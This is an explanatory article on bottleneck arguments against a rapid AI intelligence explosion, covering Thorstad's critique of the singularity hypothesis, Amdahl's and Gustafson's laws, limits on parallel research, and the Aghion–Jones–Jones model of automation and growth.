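# Bottleneck arguments against rapid AI progress

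## The argument and the bottle metaphor

A bottleneck argument is an inference from the slowest part of a process to the speed of the whole. Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that progress needs several inputs at once, including computing power, training data, human research work, chips and electricity, and that if even one essential input grows slowly, progress will be slow however fast the others grow. Sceptics use the argument mainly against the prediction that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI and so set off a runaway rise in their own abilities.

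The philosophical version comes from David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, gives five reasons to doubt the runaway prediction, and bottlenecks are the third. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had earlier released a working paper with the same title (Thorstad, 2022). *Summary* (Harris, 2024), a short digest for the institute's readers, makes Thorstad's bottle metaphor explicit by explaining that liquid can leave a bottle only as fast as its narrow neck allows.

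### What Thorstad argues against

The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, and so on. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, calls the result a singularity or intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level.

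In Thorstad's version of the claim, the general intelligence of artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. This growth ends in a break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Some defenders specify two or three orders of magnitude. Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

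Acceleration is a demanding condition. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at a steady 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Most defenders have in mind faster, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. In Nick Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

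The growth also has to last. Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model predicted that population would become infinite in 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Much of what people call rapid AI progress therefore lies outside the dispute. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" means something and that machines may come near the human level of it, so a machine that did most office work as well as people do would not refute him. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much less exposed to the objections. In an October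 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad described the weak version as growth up to roughly the human level with no claim of acceleration, and called it an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. He has a fair point about the history, since his definition follows the first anthology on the subject, from 2012, but his objections to the strong version do little to reassure someone who worries about the weak one.

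### The argument in steps

Thorstad's other four reasons are that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that finite resources and the laws of physics constrain growth, and that intelligence has risen much more slowly than the computing capacity behind it. The bottleneck argument differs from these in needing only one weak spot. Its steps are:

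1. Self-improving AI depends on many component processes, some in software (search algorithms, neural-network architectures) and some in hardware (mining, building factories and equipment, generating and distributing power).
2. If one essential component stays slow, the whole process stays slow, however much the others speed up.
3. At least one such component will probably stay slow.
4. So self-improvement will probably slow down, and anyone who predicts that it will be both fast and sustained must assume that every major bottleneck gives way.

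Thorstad's claim that one slow component slows the whole comes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose model of economic growth is built around essential tasks. His own example is an algorithm in which programmers can speed up nine-tenths of the steps but not the rest. The claim is simple arithmetic when an algorithm's steps are fixed, and Thorstad presents it that way. It is a hypothesis when applied to research, because researchers who get stuck on one step can sometimes skip it or reach the same result another way.

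The evidence that some component will stay slow is stronger for hardware than for software. On software, Thorstad notes that people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time, and that little room for improvement remains if these are already close to the best achievable performance. He gives no measurement to show that they are. On hardware, he argues that nobody can make mines, chip plants and power grids thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong argument against an explosion that needs new hardware within days, but a weaker one against growth over ten years, and it barely applies to software improvements that run on chips a laboratory already owns. In a footnote, he adds that the leading scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data and computing power, allow several of these inputs to act as bottlenecks.

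Thorstad does not present these arguments as proof. In the published version, he states that his reasons do not make the singularity hypothesis physically impossible, but place a burden on its advocates to produce strong arguments. Until they do, he thinks a low credence is appropriate. He made the same point in a comment on Harris's post, where a reader had objected that growth can accelerate even when ideas get harder to find. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns are one of five grounds for doubt and not a decisive obstacle.

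The rest of the paper is about whether anyone has met the burden of proof. Chalmers's case rests on the thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over the average person in design ability led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had run into bottlenecks, is no evidence about growth sustained over many rounds of self-improvement.

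Bostrom's argument is more formal. He sets the rate of growth in intelligence equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate of growth is proportional to *I*², which gives a hyperbola. Bostrom bases the fall in recalcitrance on Moore's law, the long-run doubling of hardware capacity, which he assumes took roughly constant effort to sustain. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant. By one leading estimate, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained the doublings by adding large amounts of labour and capital. In Bostrom's terms, a bottleneck is a source of recalcitrance that greater intelligence alone does not reduce.

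The bottleneck argument thus only lowers the initial odds of the hypothesis, and a good enough argument for the hypothesis could raise them again.

The 2022 working paper was blunter than the version published in 2024. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper, but "undersupported" in the published abstract, and he recommended a "very low" credence rather than the low one he now recommends. He also changed his description of the assumption that all major bottlenecks will give way from "implausible" to "strong". The published version adds the sentence about physical impossibility and the example of neural-network architectures; in 2022 his only software example was search. Apart from the added example, the changes all shift his judgement from the future of AI towards the evidence for an explosion.

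### Liquid leaving a bottle

Just as widening the body of a bottle does not make it empty faster, adding more of a plentiful input does not speed up a process limited by a scarce one. Harris's metaphor is accurate in this respect.

A bottle's neck limits how fast liquid flows out, but not the total amount that can flow out. If the neck passes a tenth of a litre per second, a one-litre bottle empties in ten seconds and a ten-litre bottle in a hundred. Taken literally, the metaphor supports the view that AI will improve more slowly than its fastest-growing inputs would suggest, but not the view that AI will stop improving at some level.

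A bottle also has one neck of fixed width, while research has several inputs, and companies spend heavily to expand the scarce ones by building chip factories and power stations or paying for new data. Once they have expanded one, another becomes the limit. Better AI systems may also help engineers design the next chips, whereas the liquid in a bottle doesn't change the glass. A good part of the disagreement about bottlenecks is over how much these differences matter.

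### Stopping, capping and delaying

Calling something a bottleneck can mean that it stops progress, caps its speed, or delays it. Thorstad uses language that fits all three claims. In the passage on bottlenecks, he writes that self-improvement "will slow" or "may be delayed". When he sums up his five reasons, he writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, and in his last section that growth is likely to end up "stalled". Nicholas Kruus's earlier digest of the working paper, also titled *Summary*, uses "halt" in its main statement of the argument. On a charitable reading, these verbs are consistent. An explosion is by definition accelerating growth, so anything that holds growth to a constant speed ends the explosion, even though progress continues.

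In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes mathematically between limits that stop AI progress and limits that only cap its speed. If an AI system's capability, *A*, can never pass a certain level, its curve flattens into a horizontal line and progress stops. If the limit is only on how much *A* can gain in a year, *A* has no highest level. Its curve settles into a rising straight line if the limit is on the absolute gain, or into an exponential if the limit is on the percentage gain.

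Ord thinks a particularly likely source of such speed limits is a minimum *generation time*, the time it takes for an AI system to help build an improved system. Redesigning the software scaffold around a model can take seconds, while improving the main training process takes months. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips may take decades. Ord shows that if the generation time stays above some minimum, capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date, no matter how much each round adds. Such a minimum would therefore rule out the hyperbolic growth that most defenders of the singularity hypothesis have in mind.

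Growth could still be fast even if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. If every round takes a month and raises capability by 10 per cent, capability triples in a year, grows tenfold in about two years and a thousandfold in about six, all at a constant growth rate. If the percentage gain itself rose from round to round, growth would be faster than exponential despite the minimum time per round. How much a speed limit slows progress therefore depends on how high the limit is.

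A delay is weaker than a cap because progress can continue as fast as before, or faster, once somebody removes the obstacle. Thorstad defines bottlenecks as obstacles that "hinder further improvement until they can be overcome", which fits a delay best. How much a delay matters depends on the forecast. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. A three-year wait for a chip factory would rule out a takeoff of days that needed the factory, but might only postpone a takeoff of several years.

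Thorstad's argument gives good support to delays and some support to a cap. An argument for a complete stop would need a different premise, such as a physical limit. Even when Thorstad discusses physical limits, he concludes only that growth will slow.

### One oven and many bakers

Whether a slow input caps the whole process depends on how well other inputs can replace it. A bakery can illustrate the terms economists use for this. Suppose it has one oven, which bakes 100 loaves an hour, and each baker can shape 40. One baker gives 40 loaves an hour, two give 80, and three or more give 100. The *ceiling* is therefore 100 loaves an hour, the highest output the bakery can reach when one input is fixed and the others grow without limit. The oven is also an *essential input*, because output is zero without it. The ceiling limits loaves per hour, so the bakery can still keep producing bread all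 day. Similarly, a ceiling on what AI researchers can achieve in a year limits the speed of progress but doesn't stop it.

Bakers and ovens are *complements* because more of one is worth little without more of the other. A gas oven and an electric oven are *substitutes* because the bakery can make up for less of one with more of the other. Most pairs of inputs lie between these extremes, and the *elasticity of substitution* (σ, or sigma) measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is zero if the inputs work only in a fixed ratio, as in this bakery. If extra bakers could raise the oven's output to as much as 120 loaves an hour by packing it more tightly and watching it more closely, the elasticity would be above zero, but thirty bakers still could not bake 1,000 loaves. If they could dry flatbreads in the sun instead, output would rise with the number of bakers, and the single oven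 would no longer limit it.

A fixed input puts a ceiling on output only if the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1, in which case economists call the inputs complements. Above 1, they call them substitutes. At exactly 1, every input is essential, but a fixed input still sets no ceiling. For example, when inputs simply multiply, output is zero if any input is zero, but if one input is merely fixed, output grows without limit as the others grow. In a footnote, Thorstad draws a comparison with the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of development, in which the components of growth multiply instead of adding up. Multiplication by itself makes every component essential, but it does not make a slow component a cap on growth. To establish a cap, a defender of the bottleneck argument has to show that the elasticity of substitution between the inputs to AI research is below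 1.

The main objection to bottleneck arguments is that these inputs depend on one another and can largely substitute for one another. For example, a laboratory short of data can use computing power to produce more, or look for algorithms that need less. If this objection is right, the growth of the slowest input is a poor guide to how fast AI can improve.

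## A process with one step that cannot be sped up

A computer program with fixed steps is the simplest case of a process in which nothing can replace the slow part. In Thorstad's example, programmers who can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes but not the rest can make the algorithm at most ten times faster. He credits this way of making the argument to Aghion, Jones and Jones. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), their paper, has the broader theme that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Computer scientists already knew the arithmetic as Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the sequential part of a program limits how much extra processors can speed it up.

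### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes to run, and programmers can speed up only the part that takes 90 of them. If they make that part ten times faster, it takes 9 minutes. The rest still takes 10, so the whole run takes 19 minutes, about 5.3 times faster than before. Even if the 90-minute part took no time at all, the run would still take 10 minutes, so the program can never become more than ten times faster.

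For the general case, let *p* be the share of the original running time that programmers can shorten, and *s* the factor by which they speed up that part. If the original run takes one unit of time, the new run takes (1 − *p*) for the unchanged part plus *p*/*s* for the rest. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* goes to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

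| Share of running time that programmers can shorten (*p*) | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Thorstad's example specifies the share of components that cannot be sped up, but the limit in Amdahl's law depends on their share of the original running time. Suppose one of ten components cannot be sped up. If it takes half the running time, the whole process can become at most 2 times faster, and if it takes a thousandth, at most 1,000 times faster. Thorstad's tenfold limit follows only if that component takes a tenth of the time.

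The table also shows why the ceiling is hard to estimate from early results. When the improvable part runs ten times faster, a program with a fixed share of 1 per cent runs 9.2 times faster overall, and one with a fixed share of 0.1 per cent runs 9.9 times faster. These speedups are close, although the programs' ceilings differ by a factor of ten.

Thorstad's remark that an algorithm can run no more quickly than its slowest component also needs qualification. On an assembly line, all the stages work at once on different cars, so the slowest stage sets the rate of output and speeding up any other stage does not raise it. When a program runs its steps one after another, their times add up, so speeding up any step shortens the total. The step that cannot be sped up then limits how fast the program can run, and it may not be the slowest step today.

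He concludes that bottlenecks can arise "unless every single process can be sped up at once". Taken literally, "at once" is a mistake, because the processes can be sped up at different times. If a run has ten steps of ten minutes each, and programmers make nine of them ten times faster this month, the run takes 19 minutes. If they do the same for the tenth step next month, it takes 10. That is as fast as if they had sped up all ten steps together, but they reach it a month later.

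Speeding up the other steps also makes the tenth more worth improving. Halving it would have saved 5 per cent of the original run, but it saves 26 per cent of the 19-minute run. A company in this position has a strong reason to move its best people to the slow step. They may still fail, because the step may be impossible to speed up however much time that would save.

### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster machines usually run larger problems on them. A weather service that gets a thousand times as many processors normally wants a more detailed forecast in the same amount of time, rather than the same forecast sooner.

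Suppose the hour consists of 6 minutes of sequential work and 54 minutes of work that the service spreads over 1,000 processors. A single processor would need the same 6 minutes plus 54,000 minutes, or about 900 hours, so the larger machine is about 900 times faster at this job. Gustafson's formula for the speed-up is (1 − *p*) + *ps*, where *p* is now the share of time on the *faster* machine. The speed-up grows without limit as *s* increases.

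The two formulas don't contradict each other. The 6 sequential minutes are about 0.01 per cent of the 900-hour job, and with that share Amdahl's formula gives the same answer as Gustafson's. Gustafson argued that the sequential share often shrinks as the problem grows, but it doesn't always. For example, a finer weather grid usually also needs more time steps, which the computer has to work through in order.

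*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang in The Gradient, confuses Amdahl's law with Gustafson's. A footnote uses Gustafson's name for the limit set by sequential tasks, which is Amdahl's law. But it adds that spare processors can do other tasks in the meantime, which is close to Gustafson's point.

AI companies have mostly used extra computing power as Gustafson described, to train larger models rather than to train existing ones faster. So a fixed sequential step need not prevent a company from achieving much more in each training run, though it does limit how quickly the company can finish a given run.

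### From faster programs to better AI

Thorstad's example is about how fast a program runs, while the singularity hypothesis is about how fast AI improves. Harris moves from the first to the second without comment, writing that AI systems may meet bottlenecks if some essential component is hard to improve quickly. But a component that is slow to improve may take almost no time to run. This weakens Thorstad's example of search algorithms, because by Amdahl's law, a search routine that nobody can improve significantly limits how much a program can be sped up only if it takes a sizeable share of the running time.

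Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed algorithm, but programmers can change the algorithm. Sorting a million names by repeatedly picking out the next one in the alphabet takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting them by merging ever larger sorted lists takes about 20 million, which is 25,000 times fewer, even though each comparison is no faster.

To get from the example to a limit on AI progress, Thorstad must also assume that every round of improvement includes a step that takes a fixed time and that researchers cannot avoid. This is more plausible for hardware than for software. If the assumption holds, Amdahl's law applies to each round. For example, if a round takes ten months and automation can eliminate all but one of them, rounds can come at most once a month. Ord showed that this kind of minimum generation time rules out infinite capability at a finite date.

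A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, because a laboratory could make ten years of progress at the old pace in one year. The nine-tenths figure is only an illustration. Thorstad doesn't estimate what share of AI research resists acceleration, and without an estimate the argument shows that there may be a limit to the speed-up, but not whether that limit is twofold or thousandfold.

### Research that has to happen in order

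In an example from The Gradient, scientists summarise papers and then pipette fluids into test tubes. AI can take over the summaries, but people still have to do the pipetting before they can write the next paper. If each step takes half of a project's time, automating the summaries can at most double the pace.

That holds for one project with one scientist. A laboratory short of people to pipette can hire more, or reassign the people who used to write summaries, and run several projects side by side. But ten technicians can't make a cell culture grow ten times faster. Labour limits research only while it is scarce, whereas a step that requires waiting delays everything that depends on its result, however many people or machines are available.

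*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the first sort of limit. If AI performs a share α of research tasks with unlimited computing power, and people can concentrate on the rest, research capacity can rise to at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the same people would achieve alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. When σ = 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's 1/(1 − α), so automating nine-tenths of the tasks raises capacity at most tenfold. When σ = 0.5, the same automation raises it at most 100-fold. Amdahl's law is the most pessimistic case because it assumes that doing more of one task never makes up for doing less of another.

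*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) considers when a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project could speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Money helps most when researchers can try several approaches at once, because they can then use large resources and survive the failure of any one approach. It helps less when one sub-problem must be solved before another, or when feedback is slow. If a system has to train in real time in the physical world, for example, the project will take at least as long as the training.

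### Limits on parallel research

Automation would make this question urgent, because automated researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that a fully automated research workforce could grow 100-fold, even if efficiency improves no faster than it does now. How much this would speed up research depends on how many of those researchers can do useful work at the same time.

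Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, models this question in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least build a second factory like the first, but two research teams with the same inputs may write the same blueprint, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

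Standard growth models already allow for diminishing returns to research, but they put no upper limit on the speed of progress. Suppose each doubling of research effort raises the speed of progress by about 41 per cent. A hundredfold increase in effort then makes progress ten times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it a thousand times as fast. Trammell finds the lack of a limit implausible. He writes that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, since they would have to find, build and test the improvements, probably over several rounds.

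He therefore adds an input that he calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results together. One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, software that lets many AI agents work on a project together. In symbols, if *R* stands for the raw research inputs and *P* for the amount that current technology can put to use at once, then

effective research input = the smaller of *R* and *P*

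If a laboratory's tools can make use of 10,000 agents, going from 1,000 agents to 100,000 raises its effective input tenfold instead of a hundredfold. At any given moment *P* works much like the fixed step in Amdahl's law. Unlike that step, it can grow, and Trammell's results depend on how fast:

- If *P* grows at least as fast as research inputs, the ceiling doesn't bind and the standard prediction stands.
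- If *P* grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

The model therefore matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, without added hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats hardware constraints as irrelevant if such an explosion is possible, but a limit on parallel work could still slow the process.

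Trammell gives two reasons why *P* is finite in AI research. The first is that some work has to be done in sequence. Each training step starts from the results of the last, and researchers often need the outcome of one experiment to design the next. Ten one-week experiments that build on each other take ten weeks, whether the laboratory has a thousand chips or a billion. Faster chips or methods that need fewer steps would shorten that time. The second reason is that a million agents have to coordinate. They must avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among promising directions.

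Trammell uses a calculation to answer the suggestion that a laboratory with enough chips could try everything at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. This proves that *P* has a limit, but not that the limit is close to the number of agents companies will run, and Trammell has no estimate of where it lies. He calls the speed at which *P* grows an important empirical question that hardly anyone has studied, and he still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

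### How much do more copies help?

Trammell accepts much of the reply that AI researchers should be far easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He therefore expects that the switch from people to machines could bring a large one-time jump in *P*. Agents that exchanged their internal states directly instead of writing messages might raise *P* further. But better coordination would not shorten a chain of experiments, so serial depth is the firmer of his two limits.

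Identical copies may also think too much alike. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini defended the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. A company hiring *n* more engineers would have to accept ever weaker candidates, but *n* more Avas would all be as good as the first and could learn new specialities. A commenter agreed about the first few copies, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of her blind spots. Trammell has the same worry about present models, and says that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

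The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, compares the assumptions of explosion models with experiments on groups of agents. He finds that more agents solve many problems faster, but that on harder problems the gains from adding agents often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. He concedes that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change this result.

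Such steep diminishing returns can arise when many agents propose rival solutions to one problem and the laboratory keeps only the best. If the quality of the proposals follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Extra agents help much more when their findings combine. For example, a hundred separate gains of 1 per cent, all found in the same week, multiply to a 2.7-fold improvement.

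AI research contains problems of both kinds, and people disagree about the mix. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which current systems excel, in that persistence can yield many easy gains. The blog's host notes in his introduction to Naam's article that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. This counts against the view that swarms only save time on easy problems, though it is hard to separate the effect of the swarm from that of a stronger underlying model. Mathematics is also well suited to parallel work, because agents can often check a step by reasoning alone, while testing a new training method requires an experiment.

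Some evidence suggests that automation is already speeding up AI research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. But progress can accelerate early on whether the limit on the overall speed-up is low or high, which is why the two programs with fixed shares of 1 and 0.1 per cent look so alike at first.

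Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined task, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Ideas also get harder to find as work goes on, and a longer test would make it harder to separate that effect from the inefficiency of working in parallel. They would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

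## An economy with essential tasks: the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones

Aghion and colleagues modeled how AI would affect economic growth. The economy in their model is more flexible than a computer program with a fixed list of steps, because workers can move between tasks and firms can partly make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the others. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago with machines such as the spinning jenny. The model can produce steady growth, accelerating growth or infinite output at a finite date, depending mainly on how well tasks can replace one another and on whether machines can do all of them.

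### Baumol's cost disease

The model builds on an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Sectors whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors, including many services, tend to expand. When machines make food cheap, people eat only a little more, so they spend a smaller share of their income on it. A teacher still needs a year to teach a class, but schools have to raise pay to keep teachers from leaving for sectors where wages have risen, so teaching becomes more expensive relative to food. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*.

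As slow sectors take up more of people's spending, they count for more in the average growth rate. The Gradient illustrates this with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI made writing 100 times faster and did nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size, because think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings. People would still be twice as rich as before. The disease holds growth well below the pace of the fastest sector, but it doesn't make anyone poorer.

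### Output as a combination of tasks

Aghion and colleagues turn Baumol's observation into a formula for output. Suppose the economy consists of many tasks, and let *X* be the amount that gets done of each one. Output is then

*Y* = *A* × (average of *X*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where *A* is the general level of productivity. This is a *CES production function*, short for constant elasticity of substitution. The parameter ρ (rho) determines the elasticity through σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −1 means an elasticity of 0.5, and values of ρ closer to zero mean an elasticity closer to 1.

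Aghion and colleagues assume that ρ is below zero, which makes the tasks complements. With a negative power, a task done in huge amounts adds almost nothing to the average, while a neglected task adds a very large number. The outer power 1/ρ is also negative, so a large average gives a small output, and every task is therefore essential.

Now let machines do a share β of the tasks and workers do the rest. If the economy spreads its capital *K* evenly over the automated tasks, each gets *K*/β. If it spreads its labour *L* evenly over the others, each gets *L*/(1 − β). Output becomes

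*Y* = *A* × [β(*K*/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(*L*/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As capital grows without limit, the term (*K*/β)^ρ shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative. Only the workers' part remains, and it simplifies to

*Y* = *A* · *L* · (1 − β)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

This is the ceiling on output. Output before any automation is *A* · *L*, so the last factor is the largest possible gain from unlimited machines in a share β of tasks. This factor equals the limit on research capacity given earlier, written with ρ instead of σ.

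If ρ = −1 and β = 0.9, the exponent is −2, so output can rise at most 100-fold (0.1 to the power −2). One factor of ten comes from the machines. The other comes from the workers they replace, who move to the remaining tasks and raise the labour in each tenfold. If those workers did not move, because they lacked the skills or lost their jobs, each remaining task would get only as much labour as before, and the ceiling would be (1 − β)^(1/ρ), which is 10.

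The second case is Amdahl's law. When ρ = −1, 1/*Y* is proportional to the average of 1/*X*. If *X* is the speed of a step in a program, 1/*X* is the time it takes, and the formula adds up the times. Suppose machines do *s* times as much of each automated task as workers did, and nobody changes tasks. Output then rises by a factor of 1/((1 − β) + β/*s*), which is Amdahl's formula with β as the share that programmers can speed up. The Gradient's example fits the same formula, with half the economy in each sector.

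Amdahl's law also appeared earlier as the case σ = 0, with people free to concentrate on the remaining tasks. The two descriptions apply to the same program but define *X* differently. If *X* is the number of times each step is done, then σ = 0 because the program needs its steps in fixed proportions, and the processor's time shifts to the remaining steps. If *X* is the speed at which each step runs, then ρ = −1 because the times taken by the steps add up.

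The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows the largest possible gain when machines do nine-tenths of the tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Workers stay at their old tasks | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 1 billion-fold | 10 billion-fold |
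| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters. Showing that a bottleneck will limit growth in practice therefore requires an estimate of the elasticity, not only an argument that the inputs are complements.

### Why automation can leave growth steady

Automation has gone on for two centuries, yet economic growth and the share of income going to owners of capital were both fairly steady in the United States for most of the twentieth century. A simpler model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which σ = 1, predicts that automation would raise both. Aghion and colleagues assumed that tasks are complements partly to explain why neither rose.

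In their model, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while adding machines to tasks that are already automated lowers it, because the output of those tasks becomes cheap. With ρ = −1 and β = 0.9, capital earns half of all income when there are 81 units of it per worker, but about 1 per cent when there are 8,100, even though machines do nine-tenths of the tasks in both cases.

If machines take over the same fraction of the *remaining* tasks every year, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and labour per task grows exponentially. With ρ = −1, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year raises output by 2 per cent a year in the long run, without any other technical progress. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy of this kind in which growth settles at an ordinary 2 per cent and capital's share at about a third, even as the automated share of tasks approaches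 100 per cent.

This result holds only if automation is the only source of progress. If machines also get better at the tasks they already do, growth or capital's share will usually drift. Aghion and colleagues match recent American data more closely by alternating thirty-year periods of automation with thirty-year pauses, but they admit that other parameter values produce a wide range of outcomes. The model's fit to past growth is therefore only weak evidence that it will predict future growth.

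### Automating research

The important step for the debate about runaway AI is to apply the same formula to research. *A* now stands for the stock of ideas, and the output of goods depends only on ideas and labour, so *Y* = *A* · *L*. New ideas per year equal *A*^φ times a CES combination of research tasks. Each discovery makes later ones easier if the parameter φ (phi) is positive and harder if it is negative.

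Suppose machines take over nine-tenths of research tasks at once and automation then stops. With ρ = −1 and plentiful machines, effective research effort rises 100-fold, and at first ideas arrive 100 times as fast. If φ is below 1, the speedup fades and growth returns to its earlier long-run rate, but the stock of ideas ends up permanently larger than it would have been, by a factor of 100^(1/(1 − φ)), or about 4.6 if φ = −2. A one-off round of automation raises growth permanently only if φ is exactly 1.

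If automation continues, growth can be permanently faster. When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, the growth rate of ideas settles at

(growth from automation + growth in the number of researchers) / (1 − φ)

With ρ = −1 and 1 per cent of the remaining tasks automated each year, the first term is 2 per cent. If φ = −2, a constant number of researchers would then produce growth of about 0.7 per cent a year. Without automation, growth would fall towards zero with the same number of researchers. Automation can therefore sustain growth, as a growing population of researchers does in standard growth models, but growth still settles at a constant rate.

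The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in The Gradient, makes the stronger claim that incomplete automation would produce no acceleration at all. He is right about the very long run if some research tasks are never automated, but the claim is too strong for the transition, when a 100-fold increase in research effort would certainly look like acceleration to anyone living through it.

Under full automation, machines do every research task, so new ideas per year equal *K* · *A*^φ, and no fixed supply of researchers appears in the equation. More ideas raise output, part of the output goes into more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. If φ is above zero, this loop drives output to infinity at a finite date.

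The model thus implies a sharp difference between automating 99.9 per cent of research tasks and automating all of them. In practice the difference may be hard to notice for a long time, because with ρ = −1, automating 99.9 per cent of tasks caps research effort at a million times its level without automation.

### Conditions for explosive growth

Fully automating goods production alone leads to a milder growth explosion than fully automating research. If machines make everything and technology keeps improving, output per machine keeps rising, so a constant savings rate makes the stock of machines grow ever faster. The growth rate rises without bound, but output stays finite at every date.

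A singularity at a finite date can also be far away. In the simplest self-reinforcing case, the growth rate of the stock of ideas, *A*, is proportional to *A*^φ. If that rate is initially 2 per cent a year, the stock becomes infinite after 100 years with φ = 0.5 and after 500 years with φ = 0.1. The singularity therefore does not by itself support a forecast of an explosion within months or decades.

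When tasks are complements, Aghion and colleagues find that an explosion needs every task to be automated. In the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ = 1, partial automation can be enough. They write the two production functions as

goods: *Y* = *A*^η · *K*^α · *L*^(1 − α)

new ideas per year: *K*^β · *S*^λ · *A*^φ

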